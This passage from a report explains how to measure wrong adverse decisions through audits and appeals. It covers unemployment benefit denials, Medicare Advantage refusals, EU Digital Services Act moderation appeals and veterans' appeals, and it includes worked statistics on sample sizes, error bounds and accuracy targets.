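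The row below the 2.20% helps explain it. In half of the wrong separation denials, the agency had already considered the right issue and decided it wrongly, so it had little reason to look again. Correcting these errors requires a different decision-maker, which in practice means an appeal.

Applying these rates to the estimated number of denials nationwide gives about 161,000 wrong monetary denials and 427,000 wrong nonseparation denials. Agencies had resolved about 66,000 of these wrong denials. The figures are counts of denials, and one claimant can receive several. Some nonseparation denials cost a claimant only one week's benefit. Woodbury and Vroman put the average loss in 1998 at $527 for a wrong nonseparation denial and over $2,000 for a wrong monetary denial.

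The monetary figures also show how many wrong denials a review of selected cases would miss. When the agency had recalculated a worker's eligibility before the audit without considering earnings from outside the standard period, 56% of denials were improper, compared with 6% when there had been no recalculation. But the group with no recalculation was more than nine times as large, so it contained about 60,000 wrong denials, slightly more than the other group.

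The remaining error rate is again a better guide for comparing states than the share of errors corrected. New Hampshire's agency had resolved 40% of its wrong nonseparation denials, nearly four times the national share. But it had also made such errors much more often, and 23% of its nonseparation denials were wrong. After the agency's own corrections, about 14% were still wrong, compared with 11.6% nationally.

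### The Inspector General's audit of Medicare Advantage

Health insurance has no equivalent programme, but HHS OIG, the health department's Inspector General, reported a one-off audit in April 2022. It found that 13% of the prior authorization refusals it sampled were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The random sample contained 250 refusals issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and physicians examined the medical records where the dispute was clinical. The sample was stratified, but treating it as a simple random one gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

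Some of the errors did not depend on late paperwork. Insurers told some doctors that a request lacked documents when the records already in the file were enough to approve it. In other cases, they applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules did not contain.

Given the audit's 13% error rate and KFF's finding that appeals overturned about 9.3% of all denials in 2024, appeals could have corrected anywhere from zero to 71% of wrong refusals. Out of 1,000 refusals, these rates imply that 130 were wrong and that insurers reversed 93. Nothing shows how many of the 93 were among the 130, since insurers also reverse some refusals that were right on the original file. The upper limit of 71% (93 ÷ 130) assumes that all 93 were wrong.

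The years do not match either. Patients and doctors appealed only 7.5% of denials in 2019, and using that year's figures would lower the result of the same faulty calculation to a little under half. The change in coverage criteria for 2024 may also have affected the error rate.

Auditors can trace what happened to each refusal in their sample to measure the correction share, which is the proportion of wrong refusals that were later reversed. If HHS OIG had found that insurers later reversed 10 of the roughly 33 wrong refusals it identified, the correction share would have been about 30%. The margin of error would have been around 16 points because there were so few wrong refusals.

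### How many decisions to sample

The precision of a correction share depends on the number of wrong decisions in the sample, which is much smaller than the number audited. The Department of Labor's letter includes an example report for one state that completed 128 monetary cases. The report gives an improper rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 points, and an adjusted rate of 10.55%, so the formula gives a correction share of 8.7%. But the sample contained only about 15 wrong denials, and the state had corrected about one of them, so one more correction would have roughly doubled the share.

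For a larger sample, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[s × (1 − s) ÷ w]

where s is the correction share and w is the number of wrong decisions in the sample. Suppose a state expects s to be about 13% and wants to know it to within five points. Then:

w = 1.96² × 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 174

If 11.26% of denials are wrong, the state must audit about 1,550 denials (174 ÷ 0.1126) to find 174 wrong ones. This is ten times the programme's annual minimum for each kind of denial. A state could instead pool several years of audits, provided its procedures had not changed much.

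The national sample is large enough, with 7,469 monetary denials, of which about 840 were wrong. A simple random sample with those numbers would have a margin of error of 2.3 points, but the actual margin is wider because states of very different sizes audit similar numbers of cases. Each monetary denial in California's sample represents about 1,170 others, while each one in Georgia's represents about 98, so a few unusual Californian cases can change the national figure.

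A more accurate system needs a bigger audit. If only 1% of refusals were wrong, finding 174 of them would take 17,400 reviews. But the size of the caseload hardly matters, so an organisation that refuses ten million requests a year needs about the same sample as one that refuses 100,000.

### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors' mistakes usually make a correction channel look less effective than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and the channel corrects 50 of them. Auditors who misjudge 5% of cases in each direction will recognise 95 of the wrong refusals, but they will also label 45 of the 900 right ones as wrong. If the channel didn't change any of those 45, the auditors will count about 48 corrections among 140 apparent errors. They will estimate that the channel corrects 34% of wrong refusals, when it actually corrects 50%.

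Most of this bias disappears if two auditors decide every case independently and a third settles disagreements. If each auditor is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong in only 0.7% of cases, and the estimate rises to 47%. The first two auditors would disagree on about 95 of the 1,000 cases. Their error rate can be estimated from how often they disagree, because two auditors who each err at a rate r will disagree in 2r(1 − r) of yes-or-no cases.

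Two auditors who misread the same rule will still be wrong together, so it helps to recruit at least one from outside the organisation.

Auditors should also not know whether anyone contested a decision or what happened next. An auditor who knows that a claimant won on appeal may be quicker to call the original refusal wrong, and one who knows that nobody complained may assume the decision was right. Both biases inflate the correction share. Denied Claims Accuracy is vulnerable to them because its investigators record earlier appeals and corrections in each case. A clerk could instead add that information after the auditor has signed the verdict.

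The evidence auditors examine can matter more than how carefully they examine it. Woodbury and Vroman (2000), in *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project*, tested whether a cheaper desk review, which scored the agency's existing paperwork, could replace the field investigation. The desk review could flag at most 41% of the wrong separation and nonseparation denials, however they adjusted the scoring. It missed errors that emerged only when someone spoke to the claimant or a third party.

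A file-only audit will therefore understate the number of people left with the wrong outcome, and HHS OIG's 13% may also be too low. Interviews carry a different risk, because claimants who have learned why their claims failed may change their accounts when they speak to the investigator.

### The cost of auditing AI decisions

In the pilot, each state received funding for two investigators to examine 600 denials over about a year, or roughly seven hours of paid time per case. At that pace, an audit of 1,550 refusals would take about five staff-years, and reviewing each case twice would take more than ten. At $50 an hour, a single review of each case would cost about $540,000. That is a lot for a small agency, but a company whose software refuses a million requests a year would spend about 54 cents per refusal.

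Before an audit of an AI system can start, the organisation needs a complete list of adverse decisions to sample from, including any that the software made without sending a notice. It also needs a record of the information the system had at the time of each decision and the version of the model that made it. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through the year, a single sample will average the results of the two versions, and estimating each one separately takes roughly twice as many audits. Auditors, like reviewers, should reach their own verdict before seeing the AI's output.

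Another AI system could audit every refusal cheaply, but like the desk review, it would have access only to the file. If it resembled the system that made the decisions, it might also make the same mistakes and mark wrong decisions as correct.

A safer use is to let the second system sort refusals for human auditors. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 refusals are wrong, and the second system flags 5,000 as doubtful, including 1,400 of the wrong ones. Auditing 500 flagged refusals and 1,000 unflagged ones would uncover about 146 errors, about 140 of them in the flagged group and 6 in the rest. A simple random sample of 1,500 refusals would uncover about 30.

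The auditors would then have to weight the results, counting each flagged case as 10 refusals and each unflagged case as 95. Those six unflagged cases would represent 570 wrong refusals, though sampling error alone could put the real number anywhere from about 200 to 1,200. Cutting the unflagged sample to save money would therefore be a mistake, because that group contains the errors that both AI systems missed.

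## Appeals against content moderation

Most of the appeals and audits described so far concern decisions by officials or insurers. On large online platforms, software makes many of the decisions. According to Agarwal and colleagues, automated systems now decide almost every item within their scope unless the law requires human review, and staff mainly measure how well those systems perform. Users contest millions of these decisions, and EU law requires platforms to publish the outcomes. Only a random audit can examine the removals that nobody contested, but a platform's appeal records can sometimes prove that it missed its own accuracy target.

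### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms that remove a post or restrict an account to tell the user why, in a "statement of reasons". A user who disagrees with the decision can go to court, but the DSA adds two cheaper routes.

Article 20 covers the first, an internal reconsideration that starts with a complaint to the platform. The platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means, but it is unclear how closely anyone checks compliance. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) contains a written question from January 2026 about how the Commission enforces that ban.

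Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. They can do this even after the platform has rejected their complaint, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. National regulators certify these bodies for independence and expertise, and users can choose any body that covers their kind of dispute. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* says that the bodies cannot impose a settlement. Platforms only have to engage with them in good faith.

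People can use either route to challenge a platform's removal of a post or its refusal to act on a report. For example, someone who reported a post as hateful can contest the decision to leave it up. The results therefore mix wrong removals with wrong decisions to leave something online.

The EU's out-of-court dispute system differs from the version that researchers tested. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. In the game, the outside body's rulings bound the platform. Complainants paid a significant fee and got it back only if they won, in which case the platform also paid for the dispute. Under those rules, platforms made more accurate decisions. Lawmakers then made the rulings non-binding, for fear of privatising the courts, and made the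 fee small and optional. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026, but because the bodies compete for users, all eleven certified bodies are now free to users, and the platform pays regardless of who wins.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the present system, which has neither binding rulings nor a fee. A fee that winners get back deters people with weak cases more than people with strong ones, and without it the bodies probably receive more of both. Sullivan and colleagues think the current arrangement rewards volume over quality. They write from the perspective of the platforms, which pay for the arrangement, but they are right that nobody has tested it.

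A more basic problem with the internal route is that users of Facebook and Instagram could not attach evidence to a complaint. The European Commission announced on 30 November 2026, in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, that it had made Meta's promised changes binding and that Meta had four months to carry them out. Users will get a text field to explain their complaint and will be able to attach up to three files, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*. The Commission told her that closing this part of the case does not mean it has found that Meta complies with all the relevant rules. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will look at the files and how much of that work it will automate.

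### How many decisions users contest

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them. These figures, from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), do not separate automated decisions from human ones.

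The 50 million reversals are a small share of platforms' decisions. PwC's *Revolutionizing redress* reports that platforms sent users more than 20 billion statements of reasons in little over a year. The two-year total must be at least that large, so users appealed at most about 83 of every 10,000 decisions, and platforms reversed at most about 25. Many of the other decisions probably mattered little to anyone, such as the removal of a duplicate product listing. But if even 1% of the 20 billion were wrong, appeals would have corrected at most a quarter of the errors.

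The choice of denominator matters here too. heise online's *50 million times right* reported 3.6 billion statements in the EU's public database in early 2026. The database apparently holds only some of the statements that platforms have ever issued, so that figure is the wrong denominator for two years of appeals. Using it would suggest that users appealed 4.6% of decisions, more than five times as many.

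Platforms' own reports give more detail for the second half of 2025. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added them up and found 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, of which platforms reversed 39.1% wholly or partly. The spread is wide:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
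| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 12% |

Maynard left out complaints with no disclosed outcome, so the increase from the Commission's 30% to Maynard's 39% does not show that platforms became more generous. Including Google Search's 17.8 million complaints, and assuming none led to a reversal, would lower the 39% to 28%.

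Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". It covers only contested decisions, so it has the same weakness as the health insurers' figures. SHEIN's 94% reversal rate could mean that its software wrongly removes huge numbers of listings, or that sellers rarely contest a removal unless it was obviously mistaken.

The DSA allows platforms to suspend users who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" complaints. YouTube recorded about 1.5 million such suspensions in those six months, or one for every 4.6 complaints it decided. The suspensions and the 10% reversal rate could mean that most of the complaints were unfounded. But because YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, they could also mean that it wrongly rejected valid complaints and then suspended the people who filed them. To find out which explanation is right, someone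 other than YouTube would need to re-examine a sample of the rejected complaints.

### Rulings on the merits and defaults

Very few users go on to take their dispute to an independent body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes across all very large platforms in the second half of 2025, roughly one for every 1,840 internal complaints that users lost. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them.

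That percentage is close to meaningless by itself, because it combines rulings on the content with rulings users won by default. For example, Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland, asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide for the user if nothing arrives within 30 days. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, the largest published set of results.

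| Subject of dispute | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned | Defaults for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

(The defaults for removed content and suspended accounts are calculated from the report's rounded totals.)

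Users won 88% of the disputes the body decided, including 7,378 they won by default, where the body could not examine the content. When it could examine the content, users won 59% of the time. By the body's own standard, the platforms were therefore wrong in between 17% and 88% of all the disputes it decided, depending on how it would have judged the cases it could not examine.

The 59% mostly reflects disputes over posts that were left up, because almost three-quarters of the disputes decided on the content came from people who wanted a post taken down. Three campaign groups against hate speech brought about half of those and won 68% of their cases, compared with a little under 60% for everyone else who wanted a post removed. The relevant figure for wrongful removals is 52%, the share of cases won by people trying to get their own post restored.

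User Rights, a German body, has published results for 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, including User Rights staff, reports that the platform's decision was unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings and in 72.1% of cases that received a substantive legal review. Of the cases where User Rights needed the platform to supply restricted content, it had to decide 66% with information missing, and it decided nearly all of those in the user's favor.

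The Commission reports a lower rate for the first half of 2025, when dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. This rate is hard to compare with the later ones because the Commission did not separate defaults from other rulings.

As with independent reviews of health insurance, these percentages don't measure how often platforms are wrong in general, because the reviewed cases are not a random sample. The platforms also skew the sample by choosing which content to send. A platform that sent content only when it expected to win would lower the rate at which the body overturned its decisions.

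### Why platforms don't send the content

Most of the defaults involve account suspensions. Platforms often argue that they suspended an account for the user's behaviour rather than for anything the user posted, which would put the dispute outside Article 21. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a joint paper by the dispute bodies, says that thousands of cases have been excluded because of this argument. It reproduces template replies in which platforms don't identify any post, specific rule or evidence.

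The bodies accept that the argument is sometimes right. If a platform suspends someone for logging in from a blocked device, or for running several accounts to inflate engagement, there may be no post to review. But a suspension after repeated strikes depends on the posts that led to the strikes, and the user is entitled to have each of those posts reviewed.

Platforms also give practical reasons for not sending content. Appeals Centre Europe reports that some say they cannot find it. YouTube sent the centre nothing in its first reporting period, and a YouTube spokesperson said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun sending content.

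A default therefore shows that the platform did not cooperate, for whatever reason, but does not show whether the original decision was right. Defaults are less common in disputes about posts that are still online, because the reviewer can follow the link that the user provides. About a third of those disputes ended in a default, compared with two-thirds of disputes about removed content.

### How often platforms comply

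A user who wins still depends on the platform to act, so measuring this route also requires k, the share of reversals that platforms carry out. User Rights is unusual in tracking what platforms do afterwards. It publishes two measures for 2025, which differ.

Platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, with rates of about 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

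Neither figure measures k, the share of rulings against the platform that it implements. Both include cases in which the platform conceded before any ruling, and the first also includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which left it nothing to implement. Suppose a body closes 100 cases. It sides with the platform in 20, the platform concedes 30 before a ruling, and the body rules for the user in 50, of which the platform implements 10. The first measure is then 60% and the second is 40%, but the platform has implemented only 20% of the rulings against it.

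Early concessions are still corrections, and they can be common. They made up 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, though the share ranged from around 2% at one platform to more than half at another. At the Central European Appeals Hub, a newer body in Slovakia, they made up about 10%. The platform had often had a chance to correct the decision earlier but did so only when an outsider became involved, as happens when British officials concede benefit decisions before a tribunal hearing.

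Appeals Centre Europe has much less information about compliance. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three campaign groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented. It describes some successes. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the picture in March 2026, after Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the photographer.

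Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that rulings matter even when platforms ignore them, because a large set of rulings can reveal recurring failures, such as hate speech in smaller languages that platforms' checks keep missing. This is a reasonable defence of the system as a source of information, but ignored rulings don't help people whose accounts stay suspended.

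Others have found similar problems. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, tried both routes between April 2024 and July 2025 and reported serious deficiencies. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found the system operational but still developing. It lists five problem areas, including the implementation of rulings and the exchange of case information.

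### Reversals as a minimum count of wrong removals

Appeals come from an unrepresentative group, so they can't be used to estimate the number of wrong removals. Agarwal and colleagues point out in a theoretical paper from Meta that appeals can still set a minimum. If a platform has conceded that 47,000 removals were wrong, then at least 47,000 were wrong, no matter who complained or why, though the true number could be far higher.

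The argument uses five quantities for one set of removals:

- D is the number of removals.
- R is the number reversed on appeal.
- F is the unknown number of wrong removals.
- ε is the share of reversals that were undeserved: mistakes, goodwill gestures and those based on new evidence.
- b is the error target, meaning the largest share of removals that the platform has said it will get wrong.

Then:

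F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

and the platform has missed its target if

(1 − ε) × R ÷ D > b

In the paper's example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals, reverses 47,000 and has an error target of 3%, which allows 30,000 wrong removals. If every reversal was deserved, at least 4.7% of removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. To rebut this, the platform would have to show that at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals, or 36.2%, were undeserved. In general, this break-even share is 1 − (b × D ÷ R), where b is the error target, D is the number of removals and R is the number of reversals.

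Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even share so that readers can judge it. They think it will usually be high enough for a platform to act without measuring ε, which seems optimistic. In the American pilot audit of unemployment claims, the share for separation appeals was above 60% by the auditors' standard. Meta's new upload feature may also raise ε, because a user who wins by attaching a document has not shown that the software's decision was wrong given the information it had.

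Because a partial count is also a minimum, the platform doesn't have to wait for all appeals to finish. In the example, the count would pass 30,000 reversals when about 64% of the eventual total had arrived. If the eventual total were 150,000, the count would pass 30,000 when 20% had arrived.

### What the argument assumes

The arithmetic is simple, so the conclusion depends on how the platform counts. The main conditions are these:

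- *The same decisions.* Every reversal must belong to the set of removals in D, so the platform has to follow a cohort.
- *The same question.* The second reviewer must also apply the original standard of proof, so a policy of restoring posts whenever there is doubt breaks this condition.
- *A competent second look.* A genuine reversal must identify a removal that broke the platform's own standard. The allowance for ε covers mistakes in the user's favour. Appeals that reviewers wrongly reject only make the minimum less informative.
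- *A real target.* The platform must have fixed b before it saw the outcomes, and b must apply to this particular set of removals. If b is an aspiration or a long-run average, exceeding it in one period doesn't prove a breach.

Agarwal and colleagues expect the first condition to cause the most trouble. A platform's log of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts it restored in bulk, for example after withdrawing a faulty classifier (software that sorts posts into categories). If some of those posts came from outside the set being tested, the count of reversals would be too high and the apparent breach might not be real. They recommend checking for this before concluding that the moderation is at fault.

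"Wrong" here means wrong by the platform's own rules. If the software and the second reviewer misapply a rule in the same way, the reviewer will uphold the wrong removals and the minimum will stay low. The method also doesn't measure whether the rules are fair.

### A maximum for recall

Platforms can also make the opposite mistake and leave up posts that break their rules. The usual measure of this is recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed. Precision is the share of its removals that were right. Recall is hard to measure directly because someone would have to search everything left online. But when a user reports a post and the platform then removes it for breaking the same rule, the platform has in effect admitted that it missed the post earlier.

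Let T be the number of correct removals, C the number of confirmed misses and δ the share of those that were not real misses. Then:

Recall ≤ T ÷ [T + (1 − δ) × C]

T is unknown, but it can't be larger than the total number of removals. With 1,000,000 removals, 140,000 confirmed misses and δ at zero, recall is at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%. A platform with a 95% target has therefore missed it, unless more than about 62% of the confirmed misses were not real. As a rule of thumb, a platform can't meet a 95% target once confirmed misses exceed 5.3% of removals.

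The weak point is the count of removals, which has to include those made by every system that takes down this kind of content. Suppose a second classifier had removed another 2,000,000 rule-breaking posts that the analyst left out of the count. The maximum would then be 3,000,000 ÷ 3,140,000, or 95.5%, and there would be no breach.

Posts that Appeals Centre Europe thought platforms had wrongly left up count towards C only if the platform agreed and took them down. The argument relies on errors the platform has admitted, so a platform that ignores outside rulings keeps its number of confirmed misses low.

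### Why an audit's upper limit makes a poor alarm

A platform that audits a random sample of its removals might use the audit instead of a target. Suppose the audit finds that 2% of removals were wrong, with an upper confidence limit of 2.5%. For 1,000,000 removals, that upper limit equals 25,000 wrong removals. If the platform has already reversed 30,000 of them, something is wrong, but moderation has not necessarily deteriorated.

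Agarwal and colleagues show why that does not follow. This explanation assumes for simplicity that all the reversals were deserved. They can't outnumber the wrong removals, so they can exceed the audit's upper limit only if the true number of wrong removals does too. In a sound audit, a one-sided limit at the 97.5% level is too low in at most 2.5% of samples, however good or bad the moderation is. An alarm therefore means that the platform drew an unlucky sample, that the audit was flawed or that someone miscounted the reversals.

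Suppose moderation gets much worse and 10% of removals are wrong. A sound audit will find about 10%, and its upper limit will rise to perhaps 11%. Reversals will almost certainly stay below that limit, so they won't trigger the alarm. A fixed target does not have this flaw, because it stays at 3% when the error rate rises.

The comparison is still worth making as a check on the records. If the audit and the appeals can't both be right, the platform has found a fault in its measurements. A platform that checks many categories separately should expect some false alarms. If each of 20 independent comparisons had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. In practice, the chance of a false alarm in each comparison is usually well below 2.5%.

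### Why few reversals prove nothing

If a platform reverses 0.5% of its removals, at least 0.5% of them were wrong, again assuming the reversals were correct. The true error rate might be 0.6% or 20%. Agarwal and colleagues say the best result a platform can report from this test is "no contradiction detected".

In some categories, the test cannot detect bad moderation. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, at most 2% can be reversed, so the platform will meet a target of no more than 3% however bad its moderation is. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to label such results "uninformative" and to set the rule for doing so before they look at the data.

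The EU's totals suggest that this problem is common. At most 0.8% of decisions were appealed, so platforms could have granted every appeal without contradicting a 3% target. The test depends on reversals as a share of decisions, which was at most about 0.25%, and not on the total of nearly 50 million reversals, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that the records are large enough to be useful. If 30% of appeals succeeded, users would have to contest more than 10% of removals before the reversals could exceed a 3% target.

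The method could still be useful. The EU average combines posts, adverts and product listings, and Agarwal and colleagues warn against pooling such different decisions. Users may contest suspended accounts or removed videos far more often than average, and some platforms may set much stricter targets. The researchers accept that their test would be correct but have no practical value if reversals were far below the target in every category.

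### Accuracy defined by appeal outcomes

The DSA requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. In the official template, platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall, and how they calculated them. The template does not specify what evidence a platform should use to decide whether a removal was correct.

Agarwal and colleagues identify three approaches that the text allows. A platform can re-examine a random sample of removals, which costs money but gives a figure that appeals can contradict. It can describe its accuracy in words, which leaves nothing to test. Or it can count every removal that nobody overturned as accurate:

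Accuracy = 1 − R ÷ D

This third definition is easy to compute because the platform already has both numbers, but it counts every uncontested removal as correct. For example, a platform might make 1,000,000 removals, of which 100,000 are wrong, and grant only deserved reversals.

| | Generous reviewers | Strict reviewers | No appeals allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 47,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
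| Reported accuracy | 95.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Removals that were actually right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong removals left in place | 53,000 | 88,000 | 100,000 |

The reported accuracy improves as the platform corrects fewer mistakes. Hiding the complaint form or suspending people who complain would have the same effect.

Appeals can't reveal the problem either. This definition implies an error rate of R ÷ D, which is the same rate that appeals give, so the rate from appeals can never be higher than the implied one. A reader who sees 98.8% in a platform's report therefore has to check the description of the method before giving the number any weight.

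The present rules require platforms to report the accuracy they achieved, but not to state beforehand what accuracy they were aiming for. Without a target there is no b in the formula, so even with a figure based on a proper sample, no number of reversals can show that the platform fell short. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish an error target in advance, set without reference to appeals, for each category with enough decisions to test it. They also suggest requiring each platform to publish the same target its own managers use, and to give a reason for any change, to discourage it from choosing a target so lax that it could never miss it.

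## Internal quality review and accuracy targets

A published target is useful only if someone measures performance against it, and the organisation's own staff usually do this. The most thorough test of such in-house review comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where human judges decide every case. The Board's reviewers checked a random sample of draft decisions, told judges about errors and reported accuracy above 90%. Their reviews made no noticeable difference to how the decisions fared in court.

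### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

When the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) denies a disability claim, the veteran can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and then to the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court rarely reverses the Board outright. It usually sends the case back for a new decision (a remand).

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied the Board's review programme from 2003 to 2016. The programme randomly selected 5–10% of draft decisions for review by a team of full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce remands.

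Random selection made this a natural experiment. On average, the selected drafts had the same mix of judges and claim types as the rest, so any later difference in appeals or remands had to come from the review or from chance. If the attorneys had chosen which drafts to read, they would probably have picked the weakest, and reviewed decisions might have done worse in court even if the review helped.

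Ho and colleagues used internal data on nearly 600,000 cases and found, with precise estimates, that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands.

In recent years, veterans have appealed about 8% of the Board's decisions and the court has sent back about 80% of those, so roughly 6.4% of all decisions end in a remand. If the same rates held during the experiment and the attorneys read 30,000 of the 600,000 drafts, the difference in remand rates between those drafts and the rest would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. A review that fixed everything the court objected to would have cut the 6.4% to almost nothing, a drop far larger than the margin of error.

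But the attorneys found errors in only about 6% of drafts. If those drafts were no more likely than others to end in a remand, fixing every one would have lowered the remand rate by only about 0.4 points, which is close to the smallest change detectable in the data. The result therefore shows that the review did not work as intended, but it is weaker evidence about whether judges acted on the memoranda they received.

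The comparison would also miss any benefit that reached every judge. If the attorneys' findings led to better training, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved together. Any such improvement has not much changed how often the court returns decisions. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, a May 2026 analysis by the law firm CCK Law, reports that the court returns about 80% of the decisions it reviews, in line with longstanding patterns.

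### Reported accuracy and the record in court

For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's account of the study. But when veterans appealed decisions that attorneys had cleared as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

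Those two figures are less contradictory than they look, because they describe different cases. Kenneth Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, said in its defence at a 2023 hearing that the Board's sample includes decisions that granted benefits, while the court sees only cases in which the Board "could not get to yes" (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, 2024). The test from the previous section, which treats reversals as a minimum count of errors, would not show the Board missing its current target of 92% accuracy either. The target allows 8% of decisions to be wrong, and even if every remand reflected an error, remands would show only that at least 6.4% were.

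Comparing reviews of the same decisions avoids this problem, because differences between cases can't explain a gap in the results. In the SIEPR opinion piece *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Daniel Ho and David Marcus report that the Board's attorneys identified defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions.

The Board and its critics also count the court's rulings differently. For the 2022 fiscal year, the hearing record and the GAO's review support four scores:

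| Score | Counted as correct | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 91.9% | Drafts with no error on the Board's own list | Sampled drafts under the newer of two appeals systems |
| At least 95% | Decisions that the court's judges upheld | Decisions the judges upheld or reversed outright |
| 27% | Decisions that the court's judges upheld | Decisions the judges upheld or at least partly set aside |
| 5% | Denials that the court found legally correct | Denials that veterans appealed |

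The Board's chairman published the 95% figure, which leaves out every remand, although remands are the court's usual response to a flawed decision. Zachary Stolz, a lawyer whose firm handles veterans' appeals, calculated the 27% figure from 411 decisions that were upheld and about 1,120 that were set aside. Even his figure covers only cases that reached a judge, and in most appeals, lawyers for the veteran and the VA agree to a remand before that.

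Arnold and Stolz disagreed about how much those agreed remands show about errors. Arnold compared them to legal settlements and said they mostly require the Board to explain a refusal more fully and seldom raise a veteran's payments. Stolz replied that the VA's own lawyers have to agree that the Board erred, that the law requires an adequate explanation, and that the court does not send a case back unless the error harmed the veteran. A congressman said that something changed after 69% of remands, but Arnold objected that the figure included changes made up to three years later, when the case might look quite different.

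The court mainly tests whether the Board justified its decision, and a badly explained refusal can still be the right outcome. The court's record is therefore good evidence that the Board's attorneys missed legal errors, but it doesn't show how many veterans wrongly went without benefits.

### Why the review changed so little

One possible explanation is that judges ignored the memoranda. They were free to do so, at least under the rules described in *VA Disability Benefits*, a GAO director's testimony (Curda, 2023). The Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors before sending decisions to veterans. Judges formally disputed about one finding a month, while the attorneys flagged an average of 12 drafts a month in the newer appeals system alone. The low number of disputes could mean that judges accepted the criticism or that they didn't bother to answer it.

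However, the court sent back three-quarters of the cleared decisions that veterans appealed. Judges can't have ignored memoranda in those cases, because nobody wrote any. By the court's standard, the attorneys had missed the errors.

The attorneys may also have been looking for different errors than the court. Curda found that sending a case back to the VA's benefits office unnecessarily was the most common error they recorded between 2020 and 2022, making up 31% of the total. A veteran whose case is sent back has not yet lost, so the case is unlikely to reach the court. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for remands concerned inadequate explanations. This difference is probably part of the reason, but the attorneys in the experiment did look for defective reasoning and found far less of it than the court did.

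In the process Curda describes, attorneys record only errors that are "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. A majority of the reviewing attorneys and their chief must also agree before anyone contacts the judge. The rules may have differed somewhat during the experiment, but SIEPR reports similar leniency for that period.

Such a high standard is defensible because a staff attorney should not be able to pressure a judge over a matter of opinion. But it will miss arguable errors, and a court may still send those cases back. The Board used the same standard to publish an accuracy rate, which readers could easily mistake for the share of decisions that would survive an appeal.

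### How an accuracy target can discourage correction

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the review was probably ineffective "by design", because the Board's accuracy measure discouraged correcting errors. The attorneys' findings determined the published accuracy rate, so every memorandum that helped a veteran also lowered that rate.

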